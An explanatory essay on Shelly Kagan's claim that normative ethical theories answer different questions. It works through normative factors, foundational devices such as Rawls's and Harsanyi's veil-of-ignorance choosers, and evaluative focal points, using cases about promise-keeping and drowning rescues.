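# Whether ethical theories are rivals: Shelly Kagan's argument that they answer different questions

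## The textbook contest between ethical theories and Kagan's objection to it

Normative ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that studies which acts are right or wrong, and why. It differs from metaethics, which studies the nature of morality itself, including whether there are any moral facts. Introductory textbooks commonly give each normative theory its own chapter, covering utilitarianism, contractarianism, virtue theory, and often deontology. This layout suggests a contest in which the student reads the case for each theory and the objections to it, and is then supposed to choose one.

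Shelly Kagan (1992), in *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, called this picture "exactly incorrect". He argued that utilitarianism, contractarianism and virtue theory address different concerns, so a person could in principle accept all of them at once. Much of Kagan's work concerns consequentialism, the family of views to which utilitarianism belongs, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' profile, *Shelly Kagan*. But the 1992 essay aims to sort the theories and does not argue for consequentialism or any other view.

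Kagan argues that philosophers lack a good map of their own subject. They share a general description of normative ethics, which is that it states and defends the basic principles of morality. He compares this description to a map that shows only a country's border. It separates normative ethics from metaethics but shows none of the regions inside, so people compare theories without a clear idea of what each one is meant to accomplish. His complaint has not dated much, since thirty years later the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Theory* (2022) still opens with philosophers' disagreement over what a moral theory is, including its aims and functions.

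### The theories in brief

According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one with the best results, and only well-being makes results good in themselves. Utilitarians disagree, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* explains, about whether well-being consists in pleasure, the satisfaction of preferences, or a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them. Other consequentialists also judge acts by their results alone but think that something besides well-being, such as equality or knowledge, can make results better.

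Deontologists can care a good deal about results, but they hold that something else also matters in its own right. The British philosopher W. D. Ross, whose view Huemer summarises in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, listed a number of basic duties, including keeping promises, showing gratitude to benefactors and avoiding injury to others. Ross offered no formula for resolving conflicts between these duties; a person has to judge which is more pressing in the circumstances.

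Contractarian theories hold that the correct moral principles are those that suitably described people would agree to. The agreement is hypothetical. A contractarian specifies what the parties want and know, then works out which rules they would settle on. The fact that they would settle on a rule is supposed to explain why it binds anyone.

Virtue theorists begin with character. They ask which traits a person ought to have, such as honesty, courage or kindness, and judge other things by those traits. For example, an act might count as right because an honest and kind person would do it. Kagan thinks the only belief all virtue theorists share is that character comes first.

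### One promise, several questions

Two theories are rivals when they give incompatible answers to the same question. If one witness says that a car was red and another says that it was a Ford, they don't contradict each other, because they are answering different questions about it. If the second witness says that the car was blue all over, they can't both be right. Before calling two ethical theories rivals, one therefore has to know which question each answers, and "What is the right theory of ethics?" is too vague to identify those questions.

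An example helps separate the questions. Maria has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday morning. On Friday evening, the local food bank asks her to fill in for a volunteer who has dropped out. Suppose she would do slightly more good at the food bank, even after counting her friend's disappointment and extra hours of carrying boxes, and any damage the broken promise would do to the trust between them.

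A utilitarian has to say that Maria should go to the food bank, because the results there are slightly better. A follower of Ross will probably say that she should help her friend, because a promise has weight of its own and a small gain in overall good is not enough to outweigh it. These are incompatible answers to the question of which act is right, so the two views are rivals on that question.

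If the food bank finds another volunteer, and breaking the promise would do more harm than good, the utilitarian and the deontologist both tell Maria to help her friend, but for different reasons. The utilitarian thinks helping is right because it gets the boxes carried and spares the friend disappointment, and the promise matters only through its effects. The deontologist thinks the fact that Maria promised is itself part of what makes helping right, and would be even if her friend had forgotten the arrangement. So even when everyone agrees on which act is right, the question of what makes an act right remains open.

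A further question is how Maria should decide. Even if the utilitarian is right about the original case, it does not follow that Maria ought to have sat down on Friday evening to compare the two Saturdays. She is tired, dislikes carrying furniture, and has a strong motive to overrate the food bank. People who reconsider their promises whenever something better turns up will often miscalculate, and their friends will stop relying on them. A utilitarian might therefore advise her to keep her promises without calculating, unless a great deal is at stake. If Maria takes this advice, she helps her friend, which is the wrong act by the utilitarian's own standard, even though she followed a good method in choosing it.

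### What makes an act right, and how to find out

Philosophers distinguish between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness is a statement of what makes acts right, whether or not anyone consults it when deciding. A decision procedure is the method an agent uses to decide what to do. Similarly, stream water is safe if it contains no harmful organisms, but a hiker can boil it without checking for them.

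R. Eugene Bales's *Act-utilitarianism* (1971) is the classic statement of the distinction between a decision procedure and an account of what makes acts right. Bales was responding to a common objection to act utilitarianism, the version of utilitarianism that judges each act by its own results. Critics argued that the theory is unacceptable because anyone who tries to apply it to a concrete situation runs into practical difficulties, or even paradoxes. Bales replied that this conclusion does not follow. It would follow if act utilitarianism were a decision procedure, because a procedure that nobody can carry out is a bad one. But an account of what makes acts right, or of what Bales called right-making characteristics, can be true even if nobody can apply it.

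The reply meets that objection, but a person who accepts only a criterion of rightness still does not know how to decide what to do. A utilitarian who defends the theory in Bales's way must also advise her on that. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure in which rules dominate. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls views that separate the criterion from the procedure "indirect utilitarianism" and associates them with the philosophers R. M. Hare and Peter Railton.

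Even if utilitarians recommend living by rules, as deontologists already do, the two camps still disagree about which acts are right. Maria's utilitarian friend and her deontologist friend may both tell her to keep her word without calculating, but they will still differ over whether she did the right thing by keeping it.

Bales observed that ethicists tend to fall into two camps, one insisting on respect for moral principles and the other on producing as much intrinsic value (value that something has for its own sake) as possible. As criteria of what one ought to do, the two need not conflict, since respecting the principles could always have produced the most value. According to Bales, the dispute arises because both camps believe that some acts conform to principles most people accept but do not increase intrinsic value. The standard example is keeping a promise when breaking it would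 do slightly more good.

Kagan's argument is explicitly about the criterion, not the procedure. He speaks of "morally relevant factors", features of an act that themselves count towards making it right or wrong. In his example, someone is drowning, and the fact that rowing out to her would save her life is one such factor. He means that this fact, together with any others that bear on the case, makes the act right or wrong. He does not mean that the rower appeals to it when deciding what to do, though he thinks people often do. The questions he wants to separate are therefore all about what makes acts right and why. This distinguishes his way of reconciling the theories from the familiar compromise in which utilitarianism supplies the criterion and some other theory supplies the method for daily life.

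### Kagan's account in outline

On that side of the line, Kagan distinguishes three kinds of inquiry. The first is about which features of acts count, how much they count, and what happens when they conflict. These features are the normative factors, and he sorts the plausible candidates into results, constraints, special obligations and options. The second is about what he calls the foundations, where a philosopher proposes a device, such as an agreement among hypothetical bargainers, that selects the factors and explains why they count. The third is about evaluative focal points, the kinds of thing that a philosopher judges first and then uses to judge everything else. Acts, rules, motives and character traits are all possible focal points. In Maria's case, her promise and the good she could do at the food bank are candidate factors. The claim that promises count because rational people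 would agree to a rule of keeping them appeals to a device. It also involves a choice of focal point, because the imagined bargainers are choosing a rule, not deciding what Maria should do this Saturday.

The textbook theories then answer different questions. Utilitarianism is a claim about the factors, namely that only the goodness of results has weight of its own and only well-being makes results good. Contractarianism is a claim about the device, and virtue theory is a claim about the focal point. Each theory addresses only one of these matters, so Kagan concludes that one could endorse all three.

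Deontology is still a rival to utilitarianism. Kagan defines deontology, at the level of factors, as the belief that factors besides results have direct significance, which utilitarians deny. He cites the dispute between consequentialists and deontologists as the most familiar example of a large-scale disagreement over factors. His objection is therefore narrower than the slogan "ethical theories are not rivals" suggests. It removes the textbook contest among utilitarianism, contractarianism and virtue theory, but Maria's two friends still disagree.

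Kagan returned to the scheme twice. His textbook *Normative Ethics* (1998) has one part on factors and another on foundations, and it introduces focal points with the foundational theories instead of giving them their own part. Carnegie Mellon University's *Concepts in Normative Ethics* (2012), a course handout on the book's sixth chapter, has students explain what a focal point is by comparing versions of egoism, the view that moral justification rests on the agent's own good. In 1992 Kagan had remarked that philosophers seldom studied focal points directly, with virtue theorists as the main exception. He took up the subject himself in *Evaluative Focal Points* (2000), an essay in a collection on rules and consequences.

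### How much Kagan claims

Kagan qualified the thesis from the start. He wrote that the theories are compatible "at least as they are ordinarily understood", and near the end of the essay he speaks only of "at least one plausible construal". These qualifications are necessary because writers use the theories' names for different claims, and whether the theories are rivals depends on which claims they mean. The entry on consequentialism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, counts as consequentialist any view on which the rightness of an act depends only on the consequences of the act or of something related to it, such as the motive behind it or a general rule. That includes rule consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it conforms to the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Kagan places rule consequentialism among the foundational theories,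 because its defenders use good results to explain why other things, such as promises, count in their own right. Contractarians want to explain the same thing, so someone who uses the word "utilitarianism" for a foundational view of this sort is offering a competing explanation.

The other qualification is that the theories are compatible "in principle" but almost never in practice. Kagan does not explain why they are so rarely compatible in practice, but the essay contains some reasons. Few philosophers hold only the claim that defines their school. A virtue theorist may also have firm views about which factors count and what explains them, and those views can conflict with a utilitarian's even though the claim about focal points does not. Kagan also grants that a choice in one area may restrict the choices in another. Perhaps, he writes, no plausible version of contractarianism would make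 the goodness of results the only factor that counts. Such conflicts may take a lot of work to find, because philosophers usually state their theories in very general terms.

This makes the thesis more modest than its opening line suggests, and easier to defend. A textbook author cannot assume that accepting contractarianism means rejecting utilitarianism; she has to work out both theories and find where they conflict. Likewise, anyone who hopes to hold both has to show that suitably described bargainers would agree to let Maria break her promise whenever the food bank could do slightly more good with her morning, and it is far from obvious that they would.

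## The features that make acts right or wrong

Maria's two friends disagree about one factor, her promise. Kagan's drowning case involves several more. The rower can save a drowning woman's life only by rowing out to her, but suppose the only boat belongs to somebody else, so he must steal it. The theft seems to count against going, even if her life matters more. And if the woman is his wife, he seems to owe her more than he would owe a stranger.

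Kagan stops adding details there, but suppose also that the water is so rough that the rower would probably drown too. Most people would admire him for going but would not blame him for staying on the shore.

Each detail illustrates one of Kagan's four groups of plausible normative factors: the goodness of results, general constraints, special obligations, and options. He finds this grouping useful but allows that others are possible. Within each group, philosophers have to decide which proposed factors count, what each one covers, and which outweighs which when they conflict.

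### What the four groups contain

The results of an act include everything that follows from it. Kagan (1998) stresses in *Normative Ethics* that side effects and long-term results count as much as immediate ones. The results of rowing out therefore include the owner's annoyance about the boat and whatever the woman goes on to do with her life.

Nearly everyone agrees that well-being makes results better, but people disagree widely about what else does. Suppose two people could have well-being levels of 12 and 2, 8 and 4, or 3 and 3. Someone who cares only about the total will prefer 12 and 2. Someone who gives absolute priority to the worst-off person, a principle called maximin, will prefer 8 and 4. Someone who cares only about equality will prefer 3 and 3, even though both people would be better off with 8 and 4. Most egalitarians also care about the total, so they need to say how much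 well-being they would give up for a smaller gap. Other philosophers think that distribution has no importance in itself and only seems to matter because it usually affects how well off people are. Kagan also mentions things that might make results better regardless of anyone's well-being, such as the existence of beauty or knowledge.

Constraints count against an act even when it would have the best results. The most familiar is the constraint against harming people, but it is hard to say exactly what it forbids. Suppose that the rower takes a motorboat instead and can reach the drowning woman in time only by running over a swimmer. He would be doing harm, not merely allowing it, but he would not be intending harm as a means, because the swimmer's death would not help the rescue. Whether the constraint applies to him depends on whether it forbids doing harm or only intending harm as a means.

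It is also unclear what counts as a harm. If losing property counts, then stealing the boat falls under the same constraint as breaking the owner's arm. Kagan thinks this is partly a matter of wording, since a philosopher could list a separate constraint against theft. But whether morality protects people against both setbacks, and for the same reason, is a substantive question. He raises a similar question about lying and about interfering with people for their own good. If these are forms of harm, there may be only one general constraint.

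Special obligations come from a person's history and circumstances. The least controversial ones follow from something the person freely did, such as making a promise or knowingly accepting the benefits of a shared practice. A rower who chose to marry a drowning woman has this kind of obligation to her. Obligations to parents are harder to explain this way because nobody chooses their parents. Some philosophers doubt that any special obligations arise without a free act.

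Even the plain version of the case, with a stranger in the water, may involve more than a good result. Kagan points out that many people feel a strong obligation to rescue a particular person in front of them, but not an equally strong one to help unnamed people starving far away. They also think the obligation holds when the same resources could do more good elsewhere. If the rower could spend the afternoon raising enough money to save two lives abroad, most people would still expect him to get into the boat. This suggests that they are not simply applying a general duty to save lives.

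The rower never agreed to this obligation, though. Philosophers who think that all special obligations are voluntary could reclassify it as a general constraint, because constraints bind people whether or not they have agreed to anything. Kagan is not convinced that special obligations and general constraints are deeply different. Even a general constraint against lying requires something specific of a person only in the right circumstances, such as when somebody asks him a question. The difference may therefore be one of degree, and Kagan suggests that merging the two groups would be better for some purposes. This does not affect the dispute with consequentialists, because anyone who gives either kind of factor weight of its own is a deontologist.

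Options are permissions not to do what would have the best results. Kagan tentatively explains them by treating the sacrifice an act requires of the agent as a normative factor in itself. The rower has to go out if he would only get his shoes wet, but he may stay if going would probably kill him. But a sacrifice large enough to excuse someone from helping usually cannot excuse him for doing harm to avoid it. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, Woollard gives the example of a person who may let Bob drown if jumping into the river would kill her, but may not push him in to save herself. Kagan thinks options to allow harm also have limits, since good results can outweigh even a serious sacrifice by the agent when enough is at stake.

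Kagan leaves rights off the list, although he describes stealing the boat as a violation of property rights. He does so because talk of rights is often too vague to help with analysis and can refer to several of these factors at once. To say that the owner has a right to his boat might mean that others must not take it, which is a constraint. It might also mean that he may keep it for himself when lending it would do more good, which is an option. A person could accept one of these claims and reject the other, so Kagan prefers to state them separately.

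### Where the theories contradict each other

Factoral consequentialism is the view that the goodness of results is the only normative factor with weight of its own. Its defenders can still account for every detail of the drowning case. Stealing the boat upsets the owner and makes others feel less secure about their property. If the rower's wife dies, he and their children will grieve. His own death would also be a loss, but it counts no more than anyone else's. Kagan explains in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* that consequentialists therefore set no limit on the sacrifices that morality can require. If the rower could save two strangers by giving up his life, and nothing else were at stake, he would have to do it.

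Deontologists think this account leaves something out. Suppose the rower returns the boat undamaged and nobody ever learns of the theft. A deontologist who accepts a constraint against stealing will say the theft still counted against going, while a factoral consequentialist will say it did not. They disagree even if the deontologist thinks, as a rule consequentialist might, that the constraint counts only because rules against theft have the best results, since she still gives the constraint weight of its own when judging the act.

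The two may still agree about what the rower should do, because most deontologists would let him steal a boat to save a life. They disagree when the constraint is weightier. Suppose that *n* people are drowning, and that the only way to save them is to kill one innocent person on the shore. Suppose also that the killing would have no other effects, and that neither choice would require a large enough sacrifice from the agent to create an option.

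Deontologists disagree about this case. Moderates think that saving enough lives outweighs the constraint against killing, while absolutists think that no number is enough. The number of lives required is the constraint's threshold. Kagan points out that a threshold could in principle be as low as five lives, though he expects anyone who wants to match common beliefs to set it extremely high. The table uses 1,000 only as an illustration. A threshold of nil means that the constraint has no weight, which is the factoral consequentialist's position.

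| Threshold | Killing one to save 5 | Killing one to save 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nil (factoral consequentialism) | Required | Required |
| 1,000 lives (moderate deontology) | Forbidden | Required |
| Infinite (absolutism) | Forbidden | Forbidden |

When five lives are at stake, the consequentialist disagrees with both the moderate and the absolutist deontologist. When 5,000 are at stake, the consequentialist and the moderate agree but the absolutist disagrees with them, so nobody can consistently accept more than one of the three views.

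At 5,000 lives, the consequentialist and the moderate agree only on the verdict. The consequentialist thinks that only the loss of one life counts against the killing. The moderate thinks that the constraint also counts against it, but that 5,000 lives outweigh the constraint. Larry Alexander worries that moderates treat the people they would sacrifice as expendable resources once the threshold is reached. *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* replies that the constraint still applies beyond the threshold, even though the agent may then infringe it.

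Two test cases can also fail to reveal a disagreement. A deontologist whose threshold is five lives would agree with the consequentialist in both, but would forbid killing one person to save two, three or four. Kagan treats disputes over where a finite threshold lies as arguments within a school, but two moderates with thresholds of 1,000 and 10,000 would disagree about whether one person may be killed to save 5,000.

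### Why the weights need not add up

It is tempting to turn the table into a sum. Let *v* be the value of one life and *c* the weight of the constraint against killing. Killing one person to save *n* others produces a net gain of *n* − 1 lives, so it is right when

(*n* − 1)*v* > *c*.

If *c* is zero, saving two people is enough to justify the killing, and if *c* is infinite, no number is enough. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, *c* is between 998*v* and 999*v*.

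The formula gives the verdicts in the table, but it subtracts the same amount, *c*, from the total for every killing, whatever else is true of the case. In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) argued that philosophers often rely on this kind of addition without defending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains his criticism using an argument by James Rachels. Smith stands to inherit a fortune if his young cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones has the same motive and plan, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and watches him die. Rachels thought Smith's behaviour was no worse than Jones's and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

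Kagan objected that this conclusion follows only if a factor that matters anywhere must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Philosophers would have reason to believe this if an act's moral status were the sum of separate contributions from each factor. But Kagan questioned why the factors should combine by addition rather than by multiplication or in some more complicated way.

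Other pairs of cases also point the opposite way from Rachels's. In the first case of a pair that Woollard describes, a mountain rescue worker is driving two injured people to hospital when she sees a boulder rolling towards Charlie, who is trapped on the hillside. If she stops to save him, her passengers will die, so she drives on. In the second case, the boulder is blocking the road, and she can get her passengers to hospital only by pushing it onto Charlie. Driving on seems permissible and pushing the boulder does not, although either way one person dies and two live. A single pair cannot settle whether the difference between doing and allowing harm matters morally, because Rachels's Smith and Jones cases suggest that it doesn't and the boulder cases suggest that it does.

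Warren Quinn's account of the distinction, which Woollard and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both discuss, explains how the two sets of reactions could fit together. Quinn thought that doing harm takes a stronger justification than allowing it, not that every unjustified killing is worse than every unjustified failure to save. Suppose that killing one person is justified only if it saves 1,000 lives, the figure used in the table, while letting one person die is justified if it saves two. Smith and Jones stand to gain only an inheritance, so neither comes close to justifying what he did. The rescue worker would save two lives, which is enough to justify driving on but nowhere near enough to justify pushing the boulder. The distinction changes the verdict only when the justification is strong enough for allowing harm but not for doing it.

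A factor may also lose all its force in some circumstances. Suppose the owner of the rowing boat pushed the woman into the water himself. Perhaps his objection to lending the boat then counts for nothing. That seems at least as plausible as saying that her life still outweighs his property.

Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, thinks that Kagan's target is only a careless kind of addition. He uses a view associated with Kant, on which it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. If happiness always added the same amount of value, this view would be impossible. But Brown shows that the simple rule behind that objection, on which the value of "X and Y" is the value of X plus the value of Y, is absurd anyway. "She is happy and she is happy" means no more than "she is happy", so its value would have to be twice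 itself. The only such value is zero, and the same reasoning would make everything else worthless too. The rule goes wrong by counting whatever X and Y have in common twice. Brown's corrected version is

value of (X and Y) = value of X + value of (if X, then Y),

where "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is not. "If she is virtuous, she is happy" can now be worth more than "if she is virtuous, she is unhappy", while the order is reversed for someone vicious. The values still add up, but happiness no longer has one fixed value to carry from case to case. Brown is discussing the value of states of affairs, and the rightness of acts might work differently. Even so, his correction gives no help to someone who wants to draw a general conclusion from Smith and Jones.

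So consequentialists cannot refute deontology with one pair of cases in which killing and letting die seem equally bad, nor can deontologists prove their view with the boulder example. Woollard concedes that such examples show at most that people treat the distinction as morally significant, not that it is. The contradictions in the table remain, because they depend only on the verdicts and not on how anyone combined the factors to reach them.

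### How far the work can go without foundations

Most of these arguments use judgements about imagined cases. Philosophers can ask whether the rower may run over the swimmer without first deciding whether morality rests on a hypothetical agreement. Kagan thinks they can do a surprising amount of work on the factors in this way. Two people might even agree on all the factors and still disagree about what explains them.

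Kagan finds it implausible that people could fully work out which factors make acts right or wrong without a foundational theory. They may need one to settle a factor's exact content or weight. For example, someone might conclude from her reactions to cases that saving five lives is not enough to justify a killing but preventing a nuclear war is. She is unlikely to learn from those reactions whether the threshold is 900 lives or 1,000. People will certainly need a foundational theory if they want a satisfying explanation of why the factors matter at all.

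The constraint against doing harm raises the same difficulty. Philippa Foot defended it by arguing that rights against interference are stronger than rights to assistance. Woollard agrees that they seem stronger, but points out that doing harm already seemed harder to justify than allowing it, so Foot has replaced one intuition with another. Quinn tried to give a deeper defense, arguing that if other people could destroy my body whenever they stood to gain more than I would lose, I would have no real say over it, and it would belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that this does not single out rights against interference. She thought one could instead divide rights into those concerning the upper half of the body and those concerning the lower half, and give one set priority, with a rationale no worse than Quinn's. Woollard herself proposes that someone who does harm imposes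 on the victim, whereas a requirement to help lets the victim's needs impose on the agent. She thinks people need protection against both kinds of imposition if their bodies are really to belong to them.

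## What is supposed to explain those features

Foot, Quinn and Woollard all defend the constraint against doing harm by appealing to ideas closely related to it, such as rights or a person's say over his own body. Defenders of a foundational theory instead describe a test that need not mention killing, promising or stealing, and they claim that the genuine constraints and obligations are the ones that pass it. Kagan calls such a test a foundational device.

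### What goes into a device and what comes out

A philosopher who proposes a device has to specify what goes into it, how it selects among the candidates, and what comes out. For a contractarian, the inputs are the bargainers' motives, their information and the rules on offer, and the output is the set of rules they would agree on. Suppose they would reject a rule that allows breaking promises for any small gain, and choose one that requires keeping them unless a great deal is at stake. Then Maria's promise to help her friend move house has weight of its own because the bargainers would choose that rule.

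An ideal observer theorist replaces the bargainers with one imaginary person who knows all the facts and cares impartially about everyone. What matters morally is whatever she would endorse. Kagan points out that the theorist has to say more about her before anyone can tell what that is. She might disapprove of Maria's breaking her word even to do slightly more good at the food bank, or she might care only about how much good Maria does.

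Universalization theorists ask whether everyone could act on a consideration without something going wrong. In Kant's test, the best known, people should act only on maxims (the principles behind their acts) that they could also will as universal laws. *Universalism in ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) quotes his claim that every duty derives from this test. Suppose Maria's maxim is to make promises and break them whenever she can do slightly more good elsewhere. If everyone acted on it, people would stop relying on promises, and Maria could no longer use one to reassure a friend. On one interpretation of Kant, her maxim fails the test because her promises would not serve their purpose if everyone adopted it.

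But the word "universalization" covers more than one test. Forschler, in *From Supervenience to "Universal Law"*, argues that Kant starts with the requirement that whatever justifies an act for one person must justify it for anyone in the same conditions, but then replaces it with a quite different one when he states his formula of universal law. Maria could meet the original requirement simply by agreeing that her friends may break their promises to her in similar circumstances.

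Finally, a rule consequentialist selects the set of rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted it.

Ideally, a device would both produce a list of factors and settle the details that reactions to cases leave open, such as whether the threshold for killing is 900 lives or 1,000. Kagan admits that philosophers almost never work out their devices in this much detail. Often they give little argument that the device would produce anything like the factors they already accept. Two contractarians can therefore agree on the device and still disagree about what the bargainers would choose.

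### Why "foundational" does not mean "certain"

Kagan calls contractarianism foundational because contractarians offer it as the explanation of the factors. He does not mean that a philosopher first proves that a foundational device is correct and then accepts whatever comes out of it. An explanation can be less certain than the thing it explains. For example, a doctor may explain a rash by an infection even though the rash is her evidence for the infection.

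A device and its factors can likewise support each other. If we have independent reasons to care what impartial bargainers would choose, the fact that such bargainers would choose a rule of keeping promises is some reason to give promises weight. But most people are already confident that promises have weight, so a contractarian can also cite the bargainers' choice of that rule as evidence for contractarianism. If her bargainers would permit slavery, most people would conclude that she had described them badly or that contractarianism was false.

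The American philosopher John Rawls recommended a similar back-and-forth between principles and judgements about cases. Michael Smith (2025) describes the method in *The Ethics of Agency*. When a principle conflicts with someone's judgement about a case, she should revise whichever she is less confident of, and continue until everything fits. Smith thinks this is not enough, because two people who start from different judgements can both follow the method correctly and end up with opposite principles, and one of them could start from morally monstrous judgements. A device with independent support would at least give them something else to argue about.

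### One kind of contract, several results

Rawls is also the best-known modern contractarian. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own social positions, talents or interests. The economist John Harsanyi had used much the same idea in the 1950s but reached a different result.

Suppose a chooser has to pick a policy for a society of three people without knowing which of them she will be. Policy A gives them welfare levels of 10, 10 and 1, and policy B gives them 6, 6 and 5. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, assumes that she has an equal chance of being each person and maximises her expected welfare. Her expected welfare is then the average, which is 7 under A and about 5.67 under B, so she picks A, and she always prefers the arrangement with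 the highest average. Rawls's chooser judges each policy by the worst position she might end up in, which is 1 under A and 5 under B, so she picks B. She uses maximin to choose under uncertainty, whereas the egalitarians discussed earlier used it to rank distributions.

Harsanyi argued that maximin is a bad rule for anyone to use. In his example, someone in New York has to choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that she can take only if she flies there. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires her to stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much she wants the job.

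Harsanyi also attacked the results of using maximin behind the veil. Suppose two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Maximin requires giving the drug to the cancer patient because he is worse off, but Harsanyi thought common sense agreed with utilitarians that the healthy patient should have it. His two arguments illustrate both directions of support, since the job example undermines the device on independent grounds and the antibiotic example counts against it because of its results.

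Rawls warned that counterexamples prove little, because every moral theory is probably mistaken somewhere and what matters is which comes closest overall. Harsanyi agreed about counterexamples to a theory's minor details, but not about counterexamples to its most basic principle.

Rawls and Harsanyi also disagreed about probabilities. Rawls wrote that there seem to be "no objective grounds" for assuming an equal chance of being anybody (quoted in a Pomona College course handout, 2021). Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid using probabilities, even if she never thinks about them. If someone has to choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins an election and getting $100 if he loses, her choice shows which result she thinks is at least as likely as the other. By the same reasoning, he said, someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly certain.

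The three-person example shows where that last charge applies. Choosing A over B gains the chooser 4 units if she is one of the better-off people and loses her 4 if she is the worst off. To choose B while maximising expected welfare, she need only think she is more likely than not to be the worst off. But Rawls's chooser would still take B if A gave the other two people 1,000 each, and then only an extremely high estimate of her chance of being the worst off could justify the choice on Harsanyi's terms.

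A contract can also produce a result between these two. Lara Buchak's view, which Weithman (2025) sets out and criticises in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, lets the chooser take account of every position but give extra weight to the worse ones. The chooser starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a number that depends on her chance of getting it. If that number is the chance itself, the sum is the ordinary expected value. Under A, she is sure of 1 and has a two-thirds chance of 9 more, so the expected value is 1 + 2/3 × 9 = 7. A cautious chooser uses a smaller number. In one of Buchak's examples, the chooser squares the chance, which reduces the value of A to 1 + 4/9 × 9 = 5. The value of B becomes 5 + 4/9 × 1, or about 5.44, so she chooses B.

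But she does not always agree with Rawls's chooser. The table also includes a richer version of A, in which the two better-off people get 12 each.

| How the chooser evaluates a policy | A: 10, 10, 1 | B: 6, 6, 5 | Richer A: 12, 12, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (Harsanyi) | 7 | 5.67 | 8.33 |
| Improvements weighted by squared chances (Buchak) | 5 | 5.44 | 5.89 |
| Worst position (Rawls) | 1 | 5 | 1 |

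Harsanyi's chooser prefers either version of A to B, and Rawls's prefers B to both versions of A. Buchak's prefers B to the original A but switches to A once the better-off people would get more than 11 each.

*Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (2009) separates the imaginary lottery over who the chooser will be from the real risks that people face in their lives. Given this distinction, assumptions much like Harsanyi's leave room for concerns about fairness. If two people are equally sick and there is only one dose of medicine, the chooser could prefer tossing a coin for it to handing it to one of them, even though average expected welfare is the same.

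The three-person example leaves out much of both Harsanyi and Rawls. Rawls's parties choose principles for the basic structure of a whole society, not policies for individuals with known levels of welfare. That structure distributes what he calls primary goods: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. The parties also do not know how many people will end up in each position, whereas the chooser in the example knows that one person in three will be badly off. Weithman suspects that the parties could not find out, because the answer would depend on wages, technology and people's tastes. His main argument against applying Buchak's method to Rawls's question is that, even if they could, the moral ideals that a choice behind the veil has to reflect would rule out telling them.

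In Harsanyi's argument, putting a number on how well off someone is takes a demanding act of imagination. The chooser has to imagine having that person's tastes and preferences as well as his income and health. Harsanyi thought people make such comparisons all the time, for example when they decide which friend needs their help more. He also allowed that the equal chances can represent the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same initial weight. *Contractarian ethics and Harsanyi's two justifications of utilitarianism* (2013) argues that the requirement to reason so impersonally is a strong assumption that generally conflicts with individual rationality. If so, much of the utilitarian result comes from a moral assumption and not from rational choice alone.

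Harsanyi placed Rawls's theory in the contractarian tradition and called his own utilitarian. In Kagan's classification a theory can be both, because "contractarian" describes how a philosopher reaches a conclusion and "utilitarian" describes the conclusion. Knowing that a theory is contractarian is therefore not enough to tell whether it favours A or B.

### Getting constraints and options out of good results

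A foundation that appeals only to good results can likewise support factors other than good results. Suppose that a hundred people face choices like Maria's. In 40 of the cases, breaking the promise would do one unit more good than keeping it, and in the other 60 it would do three units less. Suppose also that the accepted rule lets people break a promise whenever they think that would do more good. They break the promise in all 40 of the first cases but also, through haste or self-interest, in 20 of the others. The first 40 broken promises gain 40 units and the other 20 lose 60. A rule of keeping every promise would leave the group 20 units better off, even before counting any trust lost through the broken promises.

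If these are the only two rules available, a rule consequentialist will choose the rule of keeping promises. She will then say that Maria acts rightly by helping her friend, even if Maria's case is one of the 40, and that the promise itself helps make the act right. A utilitarian who merely advises Maria to keep her promises would still call the act wrong in that case.

Kagan classifies rule utilitarians as deontologists at the level of factors and utilitarians at the level of foundations. Critics argue that the best rule would be to do whatever has the best results, but that dispute is about whether to judge acts or rules. Kagan has more trouble defining a deontological foundation. He settles on a negative definition, that it selects the factors on the basis of something other than, or in addition to, promoting the good. This excludes egoism as well as consequentialism, since an egoist also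 appeals only to a good, the agent's own.

Harsanyi used rules to justify options. He agreed with Rawls that classical utilitarians demand absurdly much, since they leave no acts beyond the call of duty. He thought they had overlooked how much people value freedom from burdensome moral demands. A society whose moral code required constant self-sacrifice might be more prosperous, but most people would prefer to live under a less demanding code. The code with the highest average welfare would therefore let people do less than the most good they could. Under such a code, a rower who stayed on the shore because the water was dangerous might be acting permissibly. Factoral consequentialists would deny that his choice was permissible whenever going out had the better expected results.

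Harsanyi's foundation has two layers. An impartial choice supports the standard of average welfare, and that standard selects a moral code. Harsanyi (1977) connects the two layers in *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory* by using his equal-chance model to define the social utility that moral rules are meant to promote. Kagan imagines a foundation with more layers, in which egoism supports contractarianism, contractarianism supports rule consequentialism, and rule consequentialism yields the factors. Derek Parfit later argued for a layered foundation in which a Kantian contract supports rule consequentialism.

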